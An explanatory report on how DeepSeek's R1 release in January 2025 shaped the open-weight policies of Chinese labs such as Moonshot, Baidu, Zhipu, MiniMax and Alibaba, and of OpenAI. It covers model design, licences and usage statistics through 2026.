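# DeepSeek's influence on Chinese rivals and the global open-weight model race

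## What did DeepSeek release, and who was already publishing weights?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, alter it and build products on it for free. The release alarmed investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered what *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes as the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

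Over the next two years most of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals released strong models in the same way, and so did OpenAI, which had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2. How much credit DeepSeek deserves for this depends on what other labs were already doing in mid-January 2025. Several Chinese labs were publishing models before R1, one of them only five days before.

### Weights, licences and the word "open"

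A model's weights are the numbers its training produces. Together with the model's architecture, they determine its output for any input, so a person who has the weights has, for most practical purposes, the model. With suitable hardware, that person can run it without the developer's app or permission, train it further for their own purposes, and keep their data in-house. An open-weight model is one with downloadable weights.

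The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. Users send requests through an app or an API, a paid interface to a model on someone else's computers. DeepSeek's researchers had trouble reaching o1's API from mainland China, so *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares their model with o1 using scores from OpenAI's own reports.

Publishing weights also means giving up control of the model. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can train away the model's safeguards. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge this risk in the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (September 2025).

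Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source, though companies and journalists often use the two interchangeably. Under the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source software, a developer must publish the weights, the full training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. DeepSeek's release note called R1 "fully open-source", but the company published the weights, the code for running the model, a paper on the method and, with the paper's *Nature* version, samples of the training data. By the Initiative's standard, R1 is an open-weight model, as are nearly all the models in this race.

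Labs that publish weights may license them on very different terms. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, modify and redistribute a model commercially with few conditions. Some labs write their own licences, which can bar large competitors or forbid particular uses.

### What DeepSeek put out

R1 has 671 billion weights, or parameters, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It can do this because it uses a design called mixture of experts, or MoE. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. An MoE model replaces part of each layer with many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gate that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores are used, and their outputs are added together, weighted by those scores.

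MiniMax, another Chinese startup, used the same design in a model and measured the benefit in *MiniMax-01* (2025). Its engineers compared a dense model of 7 billion parameters with an MoE model of 24 billion, of which 2 billion were active at a time. For the same amount of computation, the MoE model did significantly better on tests of common sense and general knowledge. That efficiency is attractive to companies that American export controls have left short of advanced chips. DeepSeek did not invent the design, since the French company Mistral had already released an MoE model, but Meinhardt and colleagues judge DeepSeek's version particularly effective. The design saves computation but not memory, so a computer running R1 must still hold all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's sample instructions assume sixteen of Nvidia's H800 data-centre chips.

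DeepSeek also explained how it had trained the model. The team started from the base version of V3, a general-purpose model that it had released in December 2024, and gave it problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and logic. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Nobody gave it worked solutions to imitate first. For each question it wrote 16 attempts, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) graded each attempt against the rest of its group:

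advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the right attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. PPO, an older method, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO doesn't need one, so copying it takes less computing power.

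This procedure alone took a prototype, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning, and a round of training on about 800,000 model-written answers it had filtered for quality. R1 shows the user its reasoning in a separate passage before the answer.

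R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1. It trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science (71.5% to 75.7%), and badly on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%). It is fair to call R1 "near the best" in mathematics and code, but that overstates its general knowledge. DeepSeek puts the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000 in chip time, excluding the training of V3 itself.

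DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1 for the many people who don't have sixteen data-centre chips to run it on. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. With R1 as the teacher, DeepSeek trained existing open-weight models of between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters on the same 800,000 examples.

Four of those six distilled models were built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and the other two on Meta's Llama. DeepSeek also used Alibaba's models in its own research, so influence between DeepSeek and its rivals ran in both directions from the start. Its researchers had tried out their reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that their early runs on small models of other designs failed, and that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen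 model was among the larger ones on which the method began to work. They later used a Qwen model of that size to compare two ways of making a small reasoning model. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47.0% on the AIME, while distillation from R1 brought it to 72.6%. This experiment, which Alibaba's open weights had made possible, showed labs with modest resources that the cheap way to get a good small reasoning model was to train it on R1's outputs.

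V3's terms limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. For R1, DeepSeek (2025) announced that the model was now under the MIT licence and that customers could use the outputs of its API to train their own models.

### Who was publishing before R1

In 2024, developers usually built on Llama. Many Chinese labs had started with its weights and architecture, and it remained the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, until Qwen passed it in September 2025. Just before R1's release, the Chinese labs stood as follows.

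| Lab | Main models | Weights and licence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | Open; own licence with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | Mostly open under Apache 2.0; own terms for the 3B and 72B sizes; Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo closed |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | GLM-4 family (2024) | Some models open |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-Text-01 (15 January 2025) | Open; own licence with limits on large firms and on training other models |
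| Moonshot | Models behind the Kimi chatbot | Closed |
| Baidu | Ernie | Closed |

Alibaba had been publishing weights the longest of the group's larger companies, starting with Qwen in 2023 under its own licence. In June 2024 it released Qwen2 under Apache 2.0 in every size except the largest (Willison, 2024). Qwen2.5 followed in September, also under Apache 2.0 except for the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter models.

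Sources disagree about how restrictive the remaining terms were. Meinhardt and colleagues describe both of those models as limited to research, which looks too strong for the 72B. *More, Better Open Source Options*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes both as free to download, with special arrangements for commercial use. A companion piece, *Open Models for Math and Audio*, adds that the largest Qwen2 mathematics model was free to any business with fewer than 100 million monthly users. If the 72B's terms were similar, they would have restricted few businesses other than Alibaba's biggest competitors.

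These models were also strong. Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* page, in the research group's database of model capabilities, places the model sixth of the 75 that the group tracked when it came out. Before R1 appeared, Alibaba had also published an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% on the AIME in DeepSeek's tests. But Alibaba kept Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo, which it called its flagships, closed and sold access to them through an API.

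Zhipu, a startup with roots in Tsinghua University, had a similarly mixed record. It released GLM-4 models in June 2024, a coding model in July and a set of small models for phones and laptops in November. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) groups it with Alibaba as a company that was already publishing weights and went further in 2025.

Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024, and its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of proprietary models. Moonshot did not release the weights of the models behind its Kimi chatbot, or of K1.5, the reasoning model it launched at about the same time as R1. Tencent and ByteDance must have published a little before 2025, because Hugging Face counts an eight- to nine-fold rise in their releases that year.

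Hugging Face says China's AI industry was "still largely centered on closed models" before R1, with open models mostly confined to research and niche uses. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it benefits from a story about a dramatic turning point. Still, its summary is consistent with Alibaba's record. Open weights were plentiful, but most companies did not release them by default, and even Alibaba sold its flagship models only as a service.

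### Telling influence from coincidence

MiniMax (2025) announced its model on 15 January, less than a week before R1 came out. The model has 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active, and uses an unusual attention mechanism to handle very long texts. The release was not a reply to R1, though it could easily have been mistaken for one if it had come a week later.

MiniMax's release could still have been a reply to V3, which DeepSeek had published on 26 December. MiniMax could not have designed and trained a model of that size in twenty days, but it could have decided in that time to give one away. The Korea Times' March 2025 report *Open-source models and fresh funding* places the release "shortly after" V3 and quotes MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, as wishing he had "chosen open-source from day one". Yan does not mention DeepSeek in the quoted remarks. MiniMax said on its own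 site that it wanted to help developers do more research, which seems at odds with its terms. They forbade anyone to use the model or its outputs to improve another language model, and required firms with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for a licence. DeepSeek's terms five days later had neither condition.

DeepSeek had already influenced its Chinese rivals before R1. Its V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in 2024. Counting open releases before and after 20 January 2025 would therefore miss some of DeepSeek's effect, and would also include releases that were coming anyway.

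A better test is to look separately at what each lab did before R1, what it did afterwards, and what reasons its own people gave. The starting point matters because publishing a flagship model at all would be a reversal for Baidu, while Alibaba was already publishing Qwen weights. Signs of change at Alibaba would be a freer licence on its largest models or the opening of a flagship it had previously sold only through an API. Stated reasons are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, since companies like to present commercial decisions as generosity. They count for more when an executive credits a competitor, because executives don't usually gain by doing so.

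## How did R1 change what other Chinese labs released?

Moonshot and Baidu changed the most. Both had kept their main models closed, but within six months of R1 each had published the weights of one. Zhipu went from publishing its smaller models to publishing its best. MiniMax and Alibaba were already publishing weights, and mostly changed the pace and licences of their releases.

### Moonshot's reversal

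In February 2024 Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told Tencent News that open models would not catch up with closed ones any time soon. He thought closed projects attracted the talent and capital, while many contributions to open models had never gone through expensive large-scale testing. He said that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would most likely be unreasonable", because laggards were usually the ones who open-sourced their models. *Kimi*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, contrasts these remarks with Moonshot's release of the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 11 July 2025.

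Yang did not explain the change at the time, but some of his engineers did. Justin Wong wrote on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, that K2 would have attracted far less attention as a closed service. Outside developers also did work that Moonshot had no staff for, and within 24 hours they had adapted K2 to run on Apple's machine-learning software and compressed it to four bits per weight. Wong's main argument was that open weights raise standards, because a lab cannot rely on tricks to impress users when anyone can run the model and check the results. In further reasoning that Kellogg quotes in *fascinating blog by a developer on K2*, Wong said that a company with a closed chatbot can hide dozens of models and hand-built workflows behind it. He thought a startup that competed this way would lose to big firms with more people to polish the product.

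All of these reasons applied equally in February 2024, when Yang was against opening. R1 added evidence that the strategy worked. Wong said that DeepSeek had proved "capability was the best form of advertisement", and that Moonshot's only regret was that someone else had opened up the route. Moonshot had spent more on advertising than any other Chinese AI firm in 2024, but in February 2025, weeks after R1, it dropped most of its advertising on other platforms to concentrate on its models. The Korea Times reports that it also published some of its research on model architecture and training that month.

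A less flattering reading is that R1 changed Moonshot's position in the market but not Yang's opinion. Yang had said that laggards publish, and R1 had made Moonshot a laggard, since DeepSeek took the attention that Moonshot's own reasoning model might have had in January 2025. DeepSeek caused the change either way, but on this reading it may not last, because a lab that publishes when it is behind has less reason to do so once it catches up.

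### What K2 took from DeepSeek

Moonshot also based much of K2's design on V3, the DeepSeek model that R1 was built on. Liu Shaowei, another Moonshot engineer, wrote that the team had tested many architectures before training K2 and that none truly beat V3's. K2 was already going to be much larger than Moonshot's earlier models and use a newer training algorithm called Muon, so the team did not want to add an unproven architecture just to be different.

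So K2 kept V3's attention mechanism, multi-head latent attention. A language model uses earlier tokens to generate each new one, and it keeps a record of each earlier token in memory to do this quickly. DeepSeek's mechanism compresses those records, so long texts take up less memory. Su Jianlin, also at Moonshot, said the company had been looking for something better but kept DeepSeek's design as a tribute because K2 was its first large open model.

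K2 also kept V3's arrangement of experts and took it further. For each token, V3's gate picks 8 of 256 experts in a layer, and K2's picks 8 of 384. Dividing the number available by the number picked gives a measure of how sparse each model is:

V3: 256 ÷ 8 = 32

K2: 384 ÷ 8 = 48

A sparser model can have more parameters for the same amount of computation. K2 is about 50% larger than V3, but it uses 32 billion parameters for each token, compared with V3's 37 billion. Moonshot had long experimented with models that used 8 of 64 experts, a sparsity ratio of only 8. After its engineers fixed some infrastructure problems and tried higher ratios, they found large gains, and Su wrote that it felt like fulfilling a prophecy DeepSeek had made. Moonshot also made its own changes, including using fewer attention heads to offset the extra experts.

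K2 would probably exist without DeepSeek, although ChinaTalk concludes otherwise. Liu says Moonshot had other designs available, and their main drawback was that nobody had tested them at scale. Without V3, K2 might have come later or been a weaker model.

Zhipu, now Z.ai, also seems to have borrowed from DeepSeek, adopting its sparse attention method for the GLM-5 family. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's 2026 flagship, labels the architecture "glm_moe_dsa", and DSA is DeepSeek's abbreviation for DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In this method, a small scoring module picks out the earlier tokens most relevant to the current one, so the model can skip the rest.

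The evidence on Alibaba is weaker because it rests on a resemblance between models rather than an engineer's statement that his team copied one. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.8 picks 10 of 512 experts, a ratio of about 51, and adds one shared expert that it uses for every token, according to *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. V3 also has a shared expert, but Alibaba could have arrived at this layout through its own experiments.

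### Baidu, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that open models would fall further and further behind closed ones. In mid-February 2025, less than four weeks after R1's release, Baidu announced that it would open its next model, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June. A few days later, Li told investors on an earnings call that one lesson from DeepSeek was that opening the best models greatly helps adoption. Baidu released the Ernie 4.5 family on schedule under the Apache 2.0 licence. This is at least as good evidence of DeepSeek's influence as Moonshot's case, because Baidu reversed its position quickly and Li himself credited a competitor.

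Zhipu had less to change, since it had already published several models in 2024, before R1. But it sold its strongest, GLM-4-Plus, only through an API. In July 2025 it released its new flagship, GLM-4.5, under the MIT licence, which DeepSeek had also used for R1. R1 may well have prompted Zhipu to publish its best model as well.

MiniMax started publishing its models five days before R1 came out, so R1 cannot explain that decision. Yan Junjie's regret at not opening sooner isn't evidence of R1's influence either, because it concerns a decision he had already made. MiniMax did change its licence terms after R1. It put its next big releases, M1 in June 2025 and M2 in October, under Apache 2.0 and MIT respectively, which have none of the January licence's limits on large firms and on training other models. DeepSeek's choice of MIT is a plausible reason for the change, though MiniMax has not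 confirmed this.

Alibaba's first answer to R1 was a closed model, Qwen2.5-Max, which it released only through an API on 29 January 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, later told the VivaTech conference in Paris that after R1 the company's engineering leaders had cancelled the New Year holiday to speed up their work. His account is good evidence that DeepSeek affected Alibaba's pace, but no evidence that it persuaded Alibaba to publish its models. The open models that followed continued older plans. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from March 2025, was the finished version of a preview that Alibaba had published before R1.

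Alibaba loosened its license terms in April 2025, when it released every open Qwen3 model under Apache 2.0, including the largest. In earlier generations, the largest open model had come with special conditions. But Alibaba kept its top tier, Qwen-Max, closed for another sixteen months.

A before-and-after comparison leaves out labs that began building models only after R1. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed in November 2025 that some of the Chinese labs then releasing top-tier models had started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success (quoted in Willison, 2026, *13 posts tagged "kimi"*). The phone maker Xiaomi is among the newer publishers, and one of its models led a ranking of open models in October 2026 (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*).

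DeepSeek may also have led two startups that had previously published open models to scale back. By March 2025, 01.AI had turned away from training large models, and Baichuan had narrowed its work to medicine. The Korea Times presents these moves as part of a rush to respond to DeepSeek, although rising costs could have forced them anyway.

### Closing and reopening in 2026

In spring 2026 the change looked temporary. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud, and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to the labs' need for money. Investors from the Gulf had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in the Taipei Times that April, adds that Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public and now had shareholders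 to satisfy. Alibaba had never opened its Max models, so its decision was less of a break with its past than both articles suggest.

Moonshot, by contrast, kept releasing its weights but tightened the conditions. It announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July. K2's licence had been MIT with one added condition, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence is much stricter for companies that sell access to models on their own servers. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, a twelfth of K2's revenue threshold, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it makes any commercial use of K3.

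When K3's weights came out, seven companies were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and Willison notes that most charged the same prices as Moonshot. Hosts of a permissively licensed model are free to undercut its developer. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), interprets K3's licence as an attempt to capture some of the value that wide use creates. It estimates, partly from market rumour, that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together earn a little over $2 billion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn more than $100 billion.

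K3's licence fits the less flattering reading of Moonshot's conversion fairly well, since Moonshot asked for more in return as its models improved. It has kept publishing weights, though, and in early November released those of K3.1 Pro, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes as its flagship.

Alibaba followed K3 quickly. By 4 August the company had said it would open a Max model for the first time, and on the night of 12 August it published the weights of its Qwen3.8 flagship, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The version hosted on Alibaba's cloud still has extra features for commercial use. Two days later Alibaba opened a smaller Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters, according to 第一财经's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026). In an earlier headline, that outlet, the financial news service Yicai, suggested that Alibaba changed its policy because capable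 open alternatives make it hard for a closed provider to keep its API prices high. If that is right, the immediate pressure on Alibaba probably came from Moonshot, whose K3 weights were barely a week old, and DeepSeek's part was indirect.

After one generation of open-weight flagships, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8 was the only one with open weights. Alibaba has promised smaller open versions, according to the Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). That would return the company to roughly the policy it had before R1.

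Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 28 August under its own licence. Commercial use is free, but a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before offering the model to outside customers, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports.

DeepSeek's best available model is V4.1-Flash, released in September, which is the smallest in a new family and not meant to be the flagship. DeepSeek (2026) announced that V4.1-Flash had outperformed the older and supposedly superior V4-Pro, and that it would redirect V4-Pro's API traffic to the new model until a V4.1-Pro was ready. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page offers an October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, under the MIT licence.

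| Lab | Leading model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017 (October 2026) | Open | MIT |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Open | K3, its predecessor, requires larger hosting firms to sign an agreement |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open | Own licence; security review for the largest firms that host it |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed | Paid access; smaller open versions promised |
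| Baidu | Ernie 5.0 (as of spring 2026) | Closed | Paid access; older Ernie models open |

Permissive licensing has been the least durable part of DeepSeek's influence. Custom terms were common in January 2025. By that summer MIT and Apache 2.0 were normal, and Willison found that only K2 among July's main Chinese releases had a non-standard licence. Now Moonshot and Z.ai both write their own terms again, which is why Brand and Lambert remark on DeepSeek's continued use of MIT. In October DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run its models efficiently, which should lower costs for the kind of hosting company Moonshot wants to charge.

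### Reputation, the state and scarce chips

DeepSeek may get credit for some effects of other forces that were pushing Chinese labs towards open weights, such as the wish for recognition abroad. Grace Shao, an analyst quoted by The Korea Times, says that Chinese founders born in the 1980s and 1990s want to prove that their companies can innovate, and that having foreign developers use their work excites them more than the income from a single project. Wong's account of K2 also begins with recognition. Yet this ambition existed before R1, when many startups were pursuing consumer apps. DeepSeek showed them that an open model could win worldwide attention, so the desire for recognition looks more like the way R1 influenced them than a competing explanation.

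State encouragement came too late to have started the trend. According to ChinaTalk, officials began talking about open source after the industry had succeeded with it, and they provided little money. China's new five-year plan, approved in March 2026, calls for building up open-source systems, but that passage doesn't mention AI. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, a year and a half after R1. Export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October would automatically approve open-source technology, according to Brand and Lambert. Local governments have invested in the startups Zhipu and Stepfun, which both publish models, but nothing suggests that the governments made openness a condition. Alibaba still closed its flagship model four months after Xi's speech.

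The shortage of advanced chips is a more plausible reason for Chinese labs to publish their weights. American export controls have limited the labs' access to these chips since 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, says in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) that the shortage makes publishing weights more attractive but does not fully explain the practice. A lab that publishes its model can reach customers through other companies' hardware. Moonshot needed this in July, when demand for K3 used up its computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers within three days.

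The controls cannot explain why the change came in 2025, since Moonshot and Baidu had kept their models closed through more than two years of them. They better explain which labs still publish their best models. Alibaba and Baidu run large cloud businesses, so they can serve their own models at scale, and publishing their flagships would let other hosts compete for that income. Alibaba's AI products brought in 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Tencent, which also has a cloud business, had a closed flagship in the spring. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no cloud business on that scale, and all three publish their best models. That could change, because DeepSeek and Z.ai are building gigawatt-scale data centres, and with enough capacity of their own they would rely less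 on other companies' servers.

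## Did DeepSeek bring OpenAI back to open weights, and did that change who leads?

OpenAI had a stronger reason than most Chinese labs to keep its weights private, because it sold access to some of the best models in the world. But on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that the company was discussing whether to release weights. In the answer, which Willison copied down, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the top priority. When another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, Altman replied that OpenAI would still make better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side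 of history’* (2025).

In *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, Gordon dates Altman's "wrong side of history" remark to March, which makes OpenAI look slower to react than it was. Altman made the remark earlier, and on 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open model within several months. He postponed the release in June and again in July, the second time for more safety tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025.

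### What OpenAI gave away

Both models use the mixture-of-experts design and are much smaller than R1. The larger has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token, while the smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The larger uses 4 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token, or 1 in 32, the same ratio as DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI also compressed the weights, so the larger model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes. People without the sixteen chips needed for R1 could therefore run either model.

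OpenAI released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, and they were good for their size. OpenAI rated the larger one close in performance to o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models. In *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had not expected open releases to come anywhere near that class.

OpenAI withheld its training data, the details of its methods and its best models. GPT-5, released two days later, was closed. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) cites Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known architectural components so that the weights would not reveal any of the techniques behind its commercial models. OpenAI also declined to publish comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen, leaving those to outsiders.

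OpenAI let users see the open-weight models' full reasoning. It had been reluctant to show this in its commercial models because competitors could train on it.

### How much of this was DeepSeek's doing?

Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that without a release from OpenAI, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sounds alarm on China's next-gen AI advances*. "That was a factor in our decision, for sure," he said, adding that it was not the only factor but that it "loomed large".

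OpenAI had something to gain by saying this, because it was presenting itself to Washington as the builder of an American, democratic alternative to Chinese AI, and Chinese competition strengthened that pitch. The Reddit answers are better evidence, because they came within days of R1's release and included an admission that OpenAI's lead had shrunk. NDTV also names Moonshot's Kimi K2 as an influence, but K2 came out in July, more than three months after OpenAI announced its plan, so it can only have strengthened a decision OpenAI had already made.

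Interconnect's *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss*, a newsletter article published the day gpt-oss was released, goes further and argues that OpenAI would not have released it as it did without R1. Its evidence is that both companies chose a permissive licence, showed their models' full reasoning and published some of their tools. The licence is weak evidence of R1's influence, since Alibaba had used Apache 2.0 for most of its open models since 2024. The visible reasoning is stronger evidence, because R1 had made it popular and OpenAI had resisted it.

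People in the industry gave other explanations when OpenAI announced the plan. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks told Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, that he did not see it as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He pointed out that a bank might not let customer data leave its own computers, and that a manufacturer might want AI in factory machines with no internet connection. OpenAI could not sell to either. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, compared the plan to Google's practice of selling its large Gemini models as a service and giving away the smaller Gemma ones.

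OpenAI was also competing with Meta's Llama, whose licence requires any service with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. On the day he announced the plan, Altman wrote that OpenAI would not do anything "silly" like that.

These motives explain the kind of model OpenAI released better than they explain the timing. Banks had wanted to keep their data in-house for years, and Meta had been publishing Llama since 2023 without OpenAI following. R1 was new, and it showed that a free model could come close to OpenAI's best. DeepSeek probably determined when OpenAI acted, and may have settled an argument inside the company. But it did not persuade OpenAI to publish its best model, as Moonshot did. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Fortune conference that July that companies publish their models when they are behind rather than when they lead, much as Yang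 Zhilin had said in 2024. OpenAI fit that pattern by keeping its best model closed while releasing a weaker one to compete in open models, where it was behind.

### Who uses open models now

gpt-oss became very popular without returning the lead in open models to the United States. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. By their count Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, about a week before gpt-oss came out. By March 2026 the totals were 1.15 billion and 723 million, and the gap had grown from 23 million to 428 million in seven months.

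DeepSeek deserves less credit for this than the timing suggests. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, while DeepSeek had about 128 million in January 2026. Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise as a base for other people's models to Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released four months before R1. DeepSeek itself built the 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on Qwen. By May 2026, people had downloaded that version 24.7 million times, almost as often as R1 itself, at 24.8 million.

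Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including requests from automated software tests, which tend to load small models. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download to the count. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer had as many downloads as the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

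To compare like with like, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

relative adoption = model's downloads ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model

On this measure, gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after six months, one of the highest scores recorded. By May 2026, OpenAI led in downloads in both of the size classes it had entered. gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, six times as many as the next model between 100 and 250 billion parameters, though its competition was weak, since the runner-up was a Mistral model from 2024. gpt-oss-20b led among models with 10 to 50 billion parameters. DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion, with 47% of downloads, and Qwen leads among the small ones.

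A stricter count changes the order of the Chinese labs, putting DeepSeek ahead of Qwen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, counted at most one download of each model per user per day, and included image and speech models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. DeepSeek's own page accounted for 9.6% and Qwen's for 4.6%. Much of the rest went to models posted by hobbyists and online groups, many of whom repackage other developers' models, so the national shares understate downloads of both countries' models. The figures end in August 2025, just as gpt-oss was released.

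Making a derivative model, which means training a published model further, takes more effort than downloading one. Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivative models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Llama's share had fallen to 11%.

Scientific papers give a view of deliberate choices. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a language model in their research from papers that only mentioned one. Papers that use a single family are the more telling group, since a paper that compares many families will include almost anything popular. The shares for January to June 2026 were:

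| Open-weight family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |

OpenAI's closed GPT models still led the single-family papers with 44.2%. The figure for gpt-oss probably understates its current use, because research takes months to appear and many researchers would have chosen a model before August 2025. Qwen's lead is partly regional. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China.

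OpenRouter is a marketplace for model access where developers can switch between models very easily, and it records which ones they use. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of tokens among each month's ten most-used open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. DeepSeek's influence is clearest in this data. Its models handled 75.6% of the top-ten tokens in June 2025, while Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek then lost ground to other Chinese labs and was down to 31.1% by January 2026, with Xiaomi close behind. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the five most-used models on OpenRouter in July, open or closed, were open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

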